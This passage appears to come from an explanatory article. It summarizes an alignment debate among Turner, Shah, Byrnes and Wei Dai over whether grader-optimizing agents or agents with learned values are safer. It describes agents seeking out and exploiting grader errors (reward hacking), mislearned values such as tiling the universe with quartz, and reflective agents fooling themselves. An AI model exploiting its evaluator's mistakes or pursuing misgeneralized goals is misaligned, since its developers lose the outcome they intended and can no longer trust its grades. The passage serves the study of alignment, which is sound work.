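Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that Turner compares a flawed version of one design with a successful version of the other. Developers who try to make an agent care about hard work may get one that cares about something slightly different. In Shah's example, a child who values challenging tasks that require hard work enrolls in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse.

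Suppose developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an agent for the plan that produced them. The agent may come to value pictures of diamonds, or it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and eventually cover the universe in clear quartz. Either way, the developers would not get their diamonds, even though the agent would have no wish to fool a grader.

Turner replies that values do not have to be perfect. He describes a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, and an agent has many of them. Removing or weakening one may change what the agent does in some situations without ruining its behavior overall. A grader-optimizer, however, can fail because of a single badly overrated plan if its search can find that plan. Shah answers that the danger is a wrong influence rather than a missing one. If an agent strongly values pictures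 of diamonds, it will direct all of its planning ability toward them. Shah also argues that a grader does not have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot exploit its remaining mistakes.

Shah does not think that considering only a few plans settles the question either, because something has to generate those plans. In the calculation with three proposals, for example, the risk rose from 0.03% to 14% when the proposals were no longer random.

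Another objection concerns whether an agent would want to avoid its own grader's mistakes. Shah argues that if an agent cannot reflect on its grader, it makes no sense to call the grader mistaken from the agent's point of view. If it can reflect, an agent with directly learned values faces the same difficulty. Shah imagines a diamond-making agent that finds a more efficient process that adds some impurities. The agent has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The gain in efficiency gives it a reason to accept a loose definition, so it has to examine its concept carefully to avoid fooling itself.

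Turner answers that one agent may stumble on errors but wants to avoid them, whereas the other seeks them out because they raise its grades. This seems right for errors the first agent would recognize, but it does not help with the quartz, which that agent would endorse.

Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about who judges what counts as an error. A programmer and an AI both want diamonds, but each has its own concept of a diamond. Where their concepts differ, the programmer sees the AI exploiting a loophole, while the AI sees itself finding a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes argues that describing only the AI's view hides this conflict without resolving it.

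Byrnes also thinks that Turner's objections apply to simple graders that never change and face an enormous range of plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion remembered patterns and average the results, so losing a few patterns would hardly affect it. After they discussed this, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and narrowed the definition of a grader-optimizer. It now covers someone whose only goal is to find the plan they would rate as most fun, but not someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the most fun. This answers the complaint that Turner rejects every use of graders, but not the point about the programmer and the AI having different concepts.

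### Whether reflective agents avoid their own mistakes

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, questioned whether reflection works well even against errors an agent would want to avoid. People, the best available example of agents that act on values and can think about their own thinking, still invent and join cults and adopt destructive ideologies. Dai argued that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to explore as many ideas as a society does, and so encounter at least as many that mislead it.

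Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else was trying to mislead the victim, and that an agent can decide not to pursue a line of thought that seems likely to exploit its judgment. Turner compared this to planning a trip to the store, where people consider only a handful of the possible options.

Dai accepted that some movements deliberately manipulate people, but thought that many harmful ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner then agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas and took more seriously the possibility that dangerous thoughts are common, but still thought that an agent built to maximize a grade would be much worse off. They did not settle how often a reflective agent would mislead itself when nobody else is trying to mislead it.
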